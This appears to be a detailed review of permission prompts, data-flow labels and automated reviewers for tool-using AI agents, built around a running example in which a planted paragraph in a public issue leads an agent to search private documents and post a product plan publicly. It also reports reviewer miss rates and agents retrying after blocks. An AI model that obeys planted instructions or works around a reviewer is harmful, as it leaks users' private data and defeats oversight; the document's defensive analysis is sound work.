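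Accuracy varied widely between people. The model predicted every answer correctly for 12.7% of them, but only 49% of answers for one person, who generally shared data about travel and health but not about finance or shopping. A system that generalises across subjects is riskiest for people who make such distinctions.

A more basic problem is that the model learns what people choose, which may not be safe. Participants often shared data that a task didn't need, and did so 78.2% of the time when the assistant presented it as necessary. A model that predicted those answers perfectly would repeat the mistake without giving the person another chance to notice it.

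Habits formed under fatigue would cause the same trouble. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect tiredness or time pressure. Refusals are ambiguous too, because the user may be rejecting one action or the whole approach. A user who refuses to let the agent post the plan with `issues.comment` presumably doesn't want it sent with `mail.send` either, but a system that learns to block only the first tool could still allow the second.

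In the tracker example, a predictor that used only tool names would allow the next comment because the user had approved many before it. The model built by Wu, Yang and colleagues also uses the user's request and the type of data, so it might distinguish a product plan from the bug details the user usually shares. But the researchers tested it on decisions about sharing personal data with tools, so their figures don't show how well it would predict decisions about public comments or deletions.

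*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for comparing such designs and uses it to test six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could considerably improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the effort, but no design was best in every situation. The results also depended on whether the simulated users grew tired of prompts, so testing only with tireless users could lead to the wrong choice of design.

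One of the six assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary of the results, a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. An example in *Janus* shows why. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the agent has to decide whether to forward them. Perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. A "yes" could mean that this person is trustworthy, that relatives may have the details, or that the reunion isn't secret, so the software can't determine from the answer alone which rule to save.

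Users should at least be able to correct a wrong guess. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals and found two that update their rules from users' answers but give users no way to prevent or undo the update.

### Checkpoints between steps

Checkpoints reduce interruptions by letting the agent complete several steps before the user reviews them together. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate where the checks should go. The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents and found a common pattern. People checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they searched the history for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work.

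Frequent checks take time, while infrequent ones make errors harder to find and more expensive to repair. If the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, the expected time to finish the task with the next check after step *j* is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)].

*C* is the time to confirm the result at step *j*. *D*, *F* and *R* are the times to find the error, explain the correction and redo the affected steps. *V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step, and the sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest total expected time.

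In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the rest 85% to 90%. Once the user has confirmed the first step, further checks work best after steps two, three and five. The later, more reliable steps can share a check.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, made almost no difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints.

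The study therefore supports checking more often than once at the end. It didn't compare checkpoints with approval of every call, and it measured time rather than how many dangerous actions people missed. Almost every run contained an error, so participants had good reason to stay alert.

The calculation is also a poor guide to attacks because it places checks according to how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes, and assumes that redoing the work will repair them. In the study, each step succeeded between 87.5% and 93% of the time, so the chance of completing a task without an error was only about one in three. A more reliable agent would get fewer checkpoints, but a planted instruction could still mislead it at any step. In the tracker example, a check after `issues.comment` would come too late because the plan would already be public. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest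 that future systems require a check at high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

### Approving a plan at the start

A client can also ask the user to review the agent's plan before work begins. Zhou and colleagues recommend this to catch misunderstandings early, since errors at the start often come from a badly communicated goal. The 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people engage with them to some extent. But neither that figure nor the checkpoint study measures how well an approved plan prevents harmful actions.

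How well plan approval works depends largely on whether the client enforces the plan. A client that compares each call with the plan can prompt the user when the agent departs from it. Without that check, the agent can depart from the plan as soon as it reads something persuasive. In the tracker example, the plan for the summary would be to read the open issues and write an answer. The call to `docs.search` would fall outside that plan, so the client would ask before the agent had read anything private. This prompt would come earlier and be more informative than one for the final comment.

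This works because a summary needs few tools. Suppose the user had instead asked the agent to investigate the open issues and reply to the people who reported them. A sensible plan would include reading the issues, searching the documents for background and posting comments. Every call in the attack would then match a step the user had approved.

The plan can't rule out the harmful comment because the comment hasn't been written yet. When the user approves the plan, neither the user nor the agent knows what the twelfth issue contains. The user can only approve "a suitable reply", and the agent decides what is suitable after reading the stranger's paragraph. Fixing the exact text in the plan would prevent this, but then the replies couldn't depend on the issues.

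A client could ask for approval again whenever the plan changes. That would catch new tools and destinations, but not planted text that changes only what the agent writes in an approved step. Tasks that depend heavily on what the agent finds would also need repeated approvals, and the user would have to judge each time whether the change came from a genuine discovery or from someone else's instructions.

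## Can software decide which calls need a person?

A client can try to pick out the few calls that need a person instead of asking about every one. It can label the agent's data and ask only when a write would break a rule about where that data may go, or it can have a second model judge each call. Labels guarantee protection against some kinds of leak, but so far they exist only in experimental features and can cause many unnecessary prompts. Automated reviewers are already widely used and rarely interrupt anyone, but they miss some harmful calls, and nobody can predict which ones.

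### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is a security technique that predates language models by decades. It labels data at the source, carries the labels along as a program combines the data, and checks them before anything leaves. FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives each piece of an agent's data two labels:

- Integrity records whether an outsider could have written the data, which makes it either trusted or untrusted.
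- Confidentiality records who may read the data, either as "public" or "private" or as a list of people.

Combining data can only make the labels stricter. If the agent derives a result from *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both sources are, and

readers(result) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*),

so only people who may read both sources may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't supposed to have them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, Alex is the only person allowed to read both ({Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}), so the client stops the agent from replying to Marco on its own.

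Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules, which the client checks before each call:

- Trusted action: the call may run if the agent chose it without having read anything untrusted.
- Permitted flow: the call may run if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

Tools that change something have to pass the first rule. Tools that send data out need to pass only one of the two rules. The reasoning is that if the agent has read nothing untrusted, no outsider can have prompted it to share a private document. Read tools always run. When a call fails its check, the client asks the user.

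Suppose that in the six-tool example, with the planted paragraph in the twelfth issue, only the user and a few colleagues are allowed to read the documents.

| Call | Labels on the agent's context after the call | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `issues.read` | Untrusted, public | Runs |
| `docs.search` | Untrusted, private | Runs |
| `docs.read` | Untrusted, private | Runs |
| `issues.comment` | Unchanged | Fails both rules, so the client asks |

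The user sees one prompt instead of four, and the prompt can include the reason, which is that the agent has read text from outsiders and is about to make private data public. A client that asked about every write would also have shown one prompt here. But it would also ask in ordinary cases, such as when the agent has opened no documents and is only thanking people for their bug reports. This client would run that comment without a prompt, because it only posts public text in a public place.

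`docs.write` would trigger a prompt as soon as the agent had read the issues, because a stranger's text might have caused the change. `mail.send` could still send a colleague a summary of the issues without a prompt, because the issues are public. This is convenient, but planted text could get the agent to email the colleague something misleading in the user's name. Requiring such calls to pass both rules would close this gap but bring back many of the prompts.

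FIDES's guarantee covers only the data that the agent passes along. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer a little about what it has read.

### One outsider's text marks everything after it

The labels of everything in the context apply to whatever the model writes next, so reading one public issue and one private document makes the rest of the session untrusted and private. A user might ask the agent to answer forty bug reports and check the documents for background. Once the agent opens a document, all forty comments fail both rules, and the user gets as many prompts as if the client had no labels.

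*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* measured how blocking calls that break a rule affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The client in this test never asked anyone for approval, so for many of the tasks lost to blocking, a real client would have interrupted the user. The figures are the share of tasks that GPT-4o, an older model, completed when nobody was attacking it.

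| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The security results were much better. Without rules, the basic agent carried out 152 planted instructions. With rules, neither agent carried out any. The benchmark still scored a few attacks as successful, but the researchers excluded these after inspecting them, because the client had blocked the action, the rules allowed it, or the attack had changed only some text. A user might care about such text changes, for example if planted text makes a summary leave something out.

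FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. In the tracker example, it would work like this:

1. `issues.read` returns the twelve issues. FIDES stores their text in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable.
3. FIDES puts the summary in another variable and shows it to the user.

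The planted paragraph reaches only a model that can't call tools. It might spoil the summary, but the main model's context stays trusted, so the paragraph doesn't cause its later calls to fail. If the main model needs an answer to continue, FIDES can limit the second model to "yes" or "no", which gives an attacker very little influence over the main model.

Hiding the text doesn't work when the agent has to read it to decide what to do, as with "do the tasks on this list". These tasks made up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but about 43% of those in banking and Slack. The arrangement also requires more skill from the model. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16 points more with the stronger o1.

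### How many approvals remain

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests underrated labels by comparing a labelled agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected agent that could do anything. Real agents usually ask a person before consequential actions, so a fairer test would measure how many of those requests labels can remove.

They therefore count the calls in each completed task that break a rule, on the assumption that a person would approve each one. Adding these up gives the total number of approvals. They also report how many tasks the agent finishes with no approvals at all. These are their AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs:

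| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed with no approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks about every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Labels only | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA is the researchers' own agent, built on FIDES. On the 97-task benchmark, it needed about one approval for every eleven tasks it completed, while the agent without labels needed about three for every four. Adding labels alone reduced approvals by only a fifth.

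Most of PRUDENTIA's advantage comes from how it plans. Its model receives the rules along with the tools, so it can avoid steps that would break the rules. Before it opens any hidden text, it also has to explain why it needs to read it. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed somewhat more tasks than FIDES but needed 23.8 approvals to FIDES's 7.8, so its advantage disappeared. Today's models are stronger than GPT-5, so the GPT-5 figures are probably the better guide. The extra planning made PRUDENTIA roughly four to ten times as expensive per task as labels alone on GPT-4o, though Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the cost.

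PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse untrusted text, which means declaring it trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action separately.

This reduction in prompts carries a risk that the counts don't show. To endorse the twelve issues safely, the user would have to read all of them and notice the planted paragraph. A user who missed it would turn the stranger's instructions into trusted text. The comment containing the private plan would then pass the trusted-action rule, and the agent would post it without a prompt. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for declaring private data public, because whether that is appropriate depends too much on the situation. But under their rules, a mistaken endorsement can also let private data become public.

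No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would stop any harmful call they were asked about, and left the design of the prompts to future work. That assumption is generous, because participants in Yan's study approved almost half of the unrequested actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The label results are good evidence that users would see fewer prompts, but the tests did not measure how well users would answer the remaining ones.

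Michael and Roesner consider PRUDENTIA one of the two proposals closest to the permission system they want, but criticise it for relying so much on the user. One approval per eleven tasks doesn't seem like a heavy burden, at least on this benchmark.

### Labels in products

Labels have reached products only as experiments. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes how it handles an attack much like the one in the tracker example, in which a public issue tries to make an agent post a private file as a comment. The client lets the agent read the file but blocks the comment, though developers can have it ask the user instead. This version never lets private data into a public comment without approval, even if the context is trusted, so a mistaken endorsement would do less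 damage than under Kolluri and colleagues' rules.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on optional labels in GitHub's MCP server and on experimental support for them in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line agent. The server labels issues and files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. With these labels, the agent can't cause the kind of leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025. Labeling everything in a private repository as trusted is a simplification, since a colleague may paste an outsider's text into it.

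Copilot CLI enforces rules for only some of GitHub's tools and for no other MCP servers, so it doesn't yet cover a private document that leaves through a different server. To fill this gap, Microsoft has published a gateway that sits between the client and ordinary servers and adds the labels. Someone has to set it up for each tool by describing the output, writing a function that assigns the labels, and choosing a rule.

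A quicker option is to derive labels from MCP's tool hints. Microsoft suggests labeling results as untrusted if the tool deals with outside parties, and as private if it requires a login. This would label the plan correctly in the six-tool example. But if the tracker also requires a login, its public issues would count as private, and the client would ask the user to approve every reply to them.

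The opposite error is more dangerous. Agent Framework treats data from a tool without labels as trusted and public. If a user connected an unlabelled document server, the agent could post the plan without the client flagging it. MCP's defaults are more cautious and treat a tool without hints as one that may be destructive. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should make untrusted the default. It also admits that its prompts are coarse, because they name the tool and the label that caused the block but not the whole history behind it.

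Even perfect labels would miss many accidents. An agent that misunderstands its user and deletes a database may have read nothing untrusted and sent nothing to anyone, so a check based on labels would let the call through. Kolluri and colleagues say that labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not against a model's own mistakes. Such mistakes were a far more common cause than prompt injection in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

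### How an automated reviewer judges a call

An automated reviewer can catch mistakes as well as attacks, because it compares the call with what the user asked for. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, a call goes through these steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything run at once, as do calls covered by the user's narrower saved rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because the user can review and undo them later.
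3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to MCP tools. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

A separate check scans tool outputs before Claude reads them. If something looks like planted instructions, the check adds a warning to Claude's context but doesn't remove the text.

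The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation, since the job may belong to somebody else.

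This works well for the original tracker task. Even without the planted paragraph, the reviewer could tell that the user asked for a summary, not the long comment the agent is about to post. The problem would be harder to catch if the user had asked for replies to the bug reports, because a comment would then be expected. The reviewer never sees what `docs.read` returned, so it couldn't compare the comment with the plan and would have to recognise from the wording alone that the text was confidential. Anthropic accepts this loss of provenance in order to keep planted text away from the reviewer.

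Cursor similarly tries the allowlist first, then the sandbox, then the classifier. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, the classifier also receives the user's current request and custom instructions. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier allows more when little is at stake. It can open files, which gives it more information than a reviewer that sees only the call but could also expose it to text that an outsider has put in those files.

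### How often the user hears about it

In both products, the reviewer mostly decides which calls shouldn't happen, and only occasionally which ones need a person. When it blocks a call, it usually sends the reason back to the agent instead of asking the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running without a screen to ask on. Cursor asks the user only if the agent persists.

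This saves interruptions but gives a misled agent more than one try. If a reviewer missed 7% of harmful calls and each try were independent, an agent that tried three times would get through about 20% of the time. The true figure could be quite different, because real tries are not independent and Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a block.

The published figures confirm that interruptions are rare:

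- Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.
- Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them and the reviewer approved 713. It refused seven, and only three of those led to a question for the user.

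These are averages over coding work, where a sandbox handles most commands. A shell sandbox doesn't cover calls that post comments or send emails, so someone who uses an agent mainly for mail and documents would rely on the reviewer much more.

Reducing interruptions also lets more harmful calls through. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 85 of every 1,000 ordinary calls, and adding the second stage reduced this to four. But the share of harmful calls that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on real cases of an agent overstepping, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial data leaks. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

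Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Attempts to fix this with better instructions had drawbacks that outweighed the benefits.

### The results of August 2026

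When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published three main pieces of new evidence besides the experiment in which its reviewer far outperformed paid testers.

Anthropic itself produced the first, the comparison that found serious, unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged manual ones. The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe the harm was in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Auto-mode sessions had the lower rate at every level of severity.

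These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode produced six seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, but the safety systems flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automatic ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the result is encouraging but doesn't show which mode is safer.

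Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran the second test. Over two weeks it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so the improvement carried over to new attacks. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the reviewer's miss rate is probably lower in ordinary use.

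Trajectory Labs ran the third test for Anthropic, making 720 injection attempts against each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. None succeeded in auto mode, but almost none succeeded with permission checks bypassed either, so the reviewer had very little to stop. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the models than about the reviewer. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, which is weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be.

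OpenAI's reviewer had more attacks to stop in the same test, and turning it on removed roughly 70% of the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the reviewer refused 99.3% of artificial injection attacks in three categories, or 90.2% when the researchers included categories such as deletion. The attacks and the versions differed, but the gap is a reason to give outside tests more weight than a vendor's own. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer the week before the results came out.

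None of these tests examined a private document that leaves through a second MCP server.

### Should a model answer for the user?

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people can't leave these decisions to a model. They have five reasons:

- The reviewer measures each action against the user's request, and requests are often imprecise.
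- Some of what the reviewer needs to know exists only in the user's head, so even a perfect model would lack it.
- Whatever misleads the agent may also mislead the model that reviews it.
- A rule or approval from the user states what they want directly, while a reviewer has to infer it.
- Companies that build agents have all kept people involved.

The last reason has not held up. Wang and colleagues examined 21 products as of April 2026 and found none that checked an agent's actions against the user's intent in this way. They took this as a sign that experienced developers had found human approval more reliable. But Anthropic had described auto mode that March, OpenAI released its reviewer in April, and Cursor followed in May. By August, Anthropic was making auto mode the default. Adoption is not strong evidence either way, because companies also choose what their customers find convenient.

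The second reason is the strongest, and Anthropic's analysis supports it. Whether "clean up old branches" includes the copies on a shared server depends on what the user meant, and the reviewer's misses tend to involve this kind of ambiguity. A better model might detect the ambiguity more often, but the user would then have to clarify the request.

Anthropic keeps tool outputs away from the reviewer to limit the risk that planted text misleads it too. This helps, but text from those outputs can still appear in a call's arguments. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving a command, and they don't expect reviewers of this type ever to offer firm guarantees. A label rule is safer in this respect because planted text can't mislead it.

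The claim that direct approval is more reliable is the weakest reason in practice, because it assumes that people read and understand each prompt. Wang and colleagues themselves describe users who have become "OK-button machines". They want models to handle clear cases, draft rules and point out ambiguities before work begins, as long as the user has the final say.

Michael and Roesner object mainly to using a model without the user's knowledge or control. They found that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or a reviewer whose decisions users can't see or adjust. They also point out that a single company-wide policy can't suit everyone. One person may be happy for an agent to give a passport number to a small travel agency, while another would never allow it. Michael and Roesner would prefer fixed rules that software enforces the same way every time.

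The vendors' main reply is that without a software reviewer, people would realistically click "yes" or turn the checks off. Gomes and McPeak argue that constant prompts create a safety problem because people stop reading them. Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still recommends that people check such changes themselves.

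Vendors give users some control over the reviewer. Users can turn it off, and in Claude's apps they can choose "Always ask" for a single tool. In Claude Code, the reviewer is supposed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets outside, and organisations can add their own. OpenAI has published its reviewer's code. Custom instructions in plain English give weaker control, because a model has to interpret them. When Cursor tested its classifier, it looked for cases that the classifier sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked, and took these as a sign that its policy was unclear.

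The two approaches miss different problems, so a client could use both. If the user had asked for replies to the bug reports, a label rule would force a prompt before the agent posted anything drawn from the plan, even if the reviewer approved the comment. If the agent tried to delete a folder by mistake, the labels would not flag it, but the reviewer might. Anthropic has taken a small step towards combining the two. Before Claude Code pushes code to a repository, the reviewer now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

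## How should someone with several servers connected set their approvals?

Someone with several servers connected should first switch off the ones the task doesn't need, then let the remaining read tools run without approval and keep prompts for writes. Switching off a server is more reliable than relying on a prompt because it works even when the user isn't paying attention. No study has tested the whole procedure below, but some steps have experimental support and others follow from how clients work.

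### A procedure in six steps

1. **List what each server can read and where it can write.** Go by the data and not by the number of servers. A GitHub account that can open both public and private repositories needs two entries, because the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated never left GitHub's server. This step rests on reasoning.

2. **Mark the sources strangers can write to and the data that must not leave.** A public tracker gets the first mark and a folder of product plans the second. An inbox usually gets both, since anyone can send an email and the older messages are private. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives the reason: prompt injection needs an agent that can read outside content and also do something harmful, and it becomes harder if either is missing. That is the vendor's reasoning and not a measurement.

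3. **Switch off the servers the task doesn't need.** Try not to combine both marks in one session with a tool that sends data out. An agent can't call a tool that the client hasn't given it, so this follows from the design, but nobody has measured how many leaks it prevents in practice. Leaving a server connected has a cost even if the user never mentions it, because Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation on its own, according to Anthropic.

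4. **Choose a setting for each remaining tool.** Let reads run, block writes that are never needed, and ask about the rest. There is direct evidence for avoiding needless prompts, since Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in long sessions. Yan's study is a reason not to expect too much, since people shown fewer prompts still approved many unrequested actions. Dividing the tools into reads and writes is a judgement about where mistakes cost most.

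5. **State the limits in the request.** "Summarise the open issues and don't post anything" gives an automated reviewer something to compare each call with, and makes a later prompt easier to judge. The evidence comes from a research prototype: Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed most violations when it didn't know the user's instructions. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that instructions guide an agent but don't enforce anything, so this step can't replace the third.

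6. **Review saved grants and clear stale ones.** Do this whenever you connect a new server, because an old grant may then open new paths. The phone study supports the general idea, since a person's first answer was a poor guide to later ones. The timing is reasoning.

### Settings for the six tools

The table applies the procedure to the user who wants a summary of the open issues. The document and mail servers are off for this task. Their settings apply when the user turns them on for other work.

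| Tool | Setting | On for the summary? | Reason | Read-to-write paths left | Prompts expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `issues.read` | Allow | Yes | The task needs it, and the text is already public | One, to `issues.comment` | 0 |
| `issues.comment` | Ask every time | Yes | It publishes text | The same path, behind a prompt | 0 |
| `docs.search` | Allow | No | A summary of the issues doesn't need it | None | 0 |
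| `docs.read` | Allow | No | It opens data that must not leave | None | 0 |
| `docs.write` | Ask every time | No | It can overwrite a file | None | 0 |
| `mail.send` | Ask every time | No | It sends text to other people | None | 0 |

An ordinary summary should therefore produce no prompts. If a prompt appears for `issues.comment`, the agent is trying to do something the task doesn't require, which is a good reason to look closely. Someone who only summarises issues could block that tool and remove the last path too.

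If the user forgets to switch the document server off and `docs.read` is set to "Allow", the agent could open the plan without a prompt. A user who often forgets could set `docs.read` to ask. A request to open a private document in the middle of a bug summary would then alert them that the server was still on, but they would also get a prompt for every document in sessions that do need them.

### Three ways to run the same task

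| Set-up | Paths with no prompt | Paths behind a prompt | Paths that carry private documents out | Prompts in a normal summary | Prompts in the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything allowed | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything asked | 0 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Issue work without the document and mail servers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 at most, unless the agent retries |

If the user has allowed every tool, only the model's own resistance and any automated check that still applies can stop the leak. If every call needs approval, the user gets three chances to stop it after `issues.read`: the search, the opening of the plan and the comment. If the user were as likely to refuse each one as Anthropic's testers were to refuse a dangerous command (13.6%), and the chances were independent, the user would stop the leak a little over a third of the time (1 − 0.864³). This is only an illustration,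 because the first two prompts look harmless and may be refused less often, while a careful reader might well notice a product plan in a comment.

Without the document server, the agent has no tool for finding the private plan. The text never enters the model's context, so the agent can't paste, summarise or rephrase it in a comment, whatever the user approves. The planted paragraph might still lead the agent to post something silly, but the write prompt gives the user a chance to stop that.

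This only works if the documents are really out of reach:

- The issue work needs a new session. Switching the server off halfway through doesn't remove documents that the agent has already read.
- Memory can carry information between sessions. Anthropic explains that Claude's cloud sessions start from what it remembers of earlier chats. A user can turn memory off for one task, but only before sending the first message.
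- Another tool may reach the same documents. If the agent can use a browser that is signed in to the document service, switching off the server isn't enough.

Some tasks need both servers, such as answering bug reports with background from internal documents. The user can often split such a task into two sessions. In the first, the agent writes a short background note from the documents, without access to the tracker. The user reads the note, removes anything private and pastes it into a second session that has the tracker but no documents. This takes some manual work, but the user reviews one short text, and the agent writes it before reading anything from the tracker.

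Splitting sessions by server doesn't help when one server holds both public and private data. In that case, the user needs a narrower login, such as one that can open only the public repository. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* recommends giving credentials only the service permissions the task requires. This limit still applies if the user later clicks "always allow" by mistake.

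### How to express these settings in each client

| Aim | Claude | Cursor | VS Code (Copilot sessions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch a server off for a task | A switch for each conversation, in the "+" menu | A switch for each server, under Customize, then MCPs | Turn its tools off in the Tools tab |
| Let a read tool run | "Needs approval" in Auto, or "Always allow" in Manual | An exact allowlist entry, such as `issues:read` | Tick the tool in Manage Tool Approval |
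| Get a prompt for every write | "Always ask", or "Needs approval" in Manual | Allowlist mode, with the write tools left off the list | Manual, with no saved approval for the tool |
| Remove one tool | "Blocked" | Click the tool's name in the chat panel's list | Turn it off in the Tools tab |

Claude fits the procedure best because its switches apply to a single conversation. According to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, the selection in VS Code lasts beyond the current request, so the user has to remember to change it back. Cursor's help page describes its server switch as a general setting, so it is worth checking before each task.

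In Claude's Auto mode, leaving read tools at "Needs approval" is better than choosing "Always allow" because it keeps the automated check in place.

The choice is harder for writes. "Always ask" replaces the automated check with the user's own answer, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that this would leave most people worse off when a command is obviously dangerous. But the user knows which text is confidential, and the automated reviewer may lack that information. "Always ask" makes sense for a few rare, serious writes that the user will actually read, such as sending email. Someone who expects to click through forty prompts is probably safer leaving the tool at "Needs approval" in Auto mode.

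Cursor users face the same choice for a whole session. In Auto-review, they can instruct the classifier to block comments so that they get a prompt, but Cursor doesn't enforce that instruction. Allowlist mode is therefore more predictable. Exact entries are safer there than wildcards, because `issues:*` would include the comment tool and `*:read` would also apply to servers the user installs later.

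In VS Code, pre-approving a tool to run does not turn off the separate review of its results. Keeping that review for `issues.read` adds a prompt to the summary, but it covers the only source that strangers can write to.

For a GitHub tracker, the user can also limit access at the server. GitHub's server has a read-only version that offers no write tools, so the limit doesn't depend on the client's approvals. According to Anthropic, setting up this version in Claude can require registering a GitHub App. Blocking the write tools individually is easier.

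The companies are fairly open about what approvals don't protect:

- Anthropic's limits on network access don't apply to MCP tools. Restricting which websites Claude's code can contact won't stop a mail connector from sending a message.
- Cursor has extra protections that can require approval for browser tools, file deletion and changes outside the project, even when a mode would otherwise run them. None of these covers a comment or email sent through an MCP server.
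- Microsoft points out that Manual doesn't prompt for every action, because saved approvals, rules and decisions by the software that runs the agent can let calls through. An organisation's policy that makes a tool ineligible for automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that a person confirms each call in a Copilot session either.

Scheduled tasks need stricter settings because nobody may be there to answer a prompt. Anthropic advises against scheduling anything that opens sensitive files or sends messages. A scheduled summary should have access only to `issues.read`.

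### Clearing old grants

Anthropic warns that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time, so an "always allow" grant may later permit more than it did when the user approved it. Someone reviewing their grants should keep one for a write tool only if they still use the tool often and could tolerate its worst result. They should keep read grants only for servers they still use.

Two kinds of approval are easy to overlook. In VS Code, an approval for "this session" can still apply if the user closes the window and later resumes that session. In Claude, a scheduled task can have its own approval, labelled "Allow for all scheduled runs".

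Clearing grants leaves the login in place. To end access, the user has to disconnect the service in the client or revoke the client's access in the service's security settings. If the agent has already sent something it shouldn't have, Microsoft advises stopping the request, checking whether other sessions or background commands are still running, and reviewing what happened before continuing. Stopping the agent doesn't withdraw a comment or an email, so the user has to undo those in the service itself. The user also has to replace any exposed credentials.

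### Questions to ask at a write prompt

With these settings, most of the remaining prompts concern writes, and four questions cover the main ways a write can go wrong.

1. **Does the action serve the request?** A summary doesn't require a comment, so the user can refuse `issues.comment` without reading any further.
2. **What data does it carry?** Read the text or open the file that is about to leave. In VS Code, this means expanding the tool's details before choosing "Allow Once". Microsoft advises relying on these inputs and not only on the agent's explanation, which planted text may have shaped. If the prompt doesn't show the inputs, refuse.
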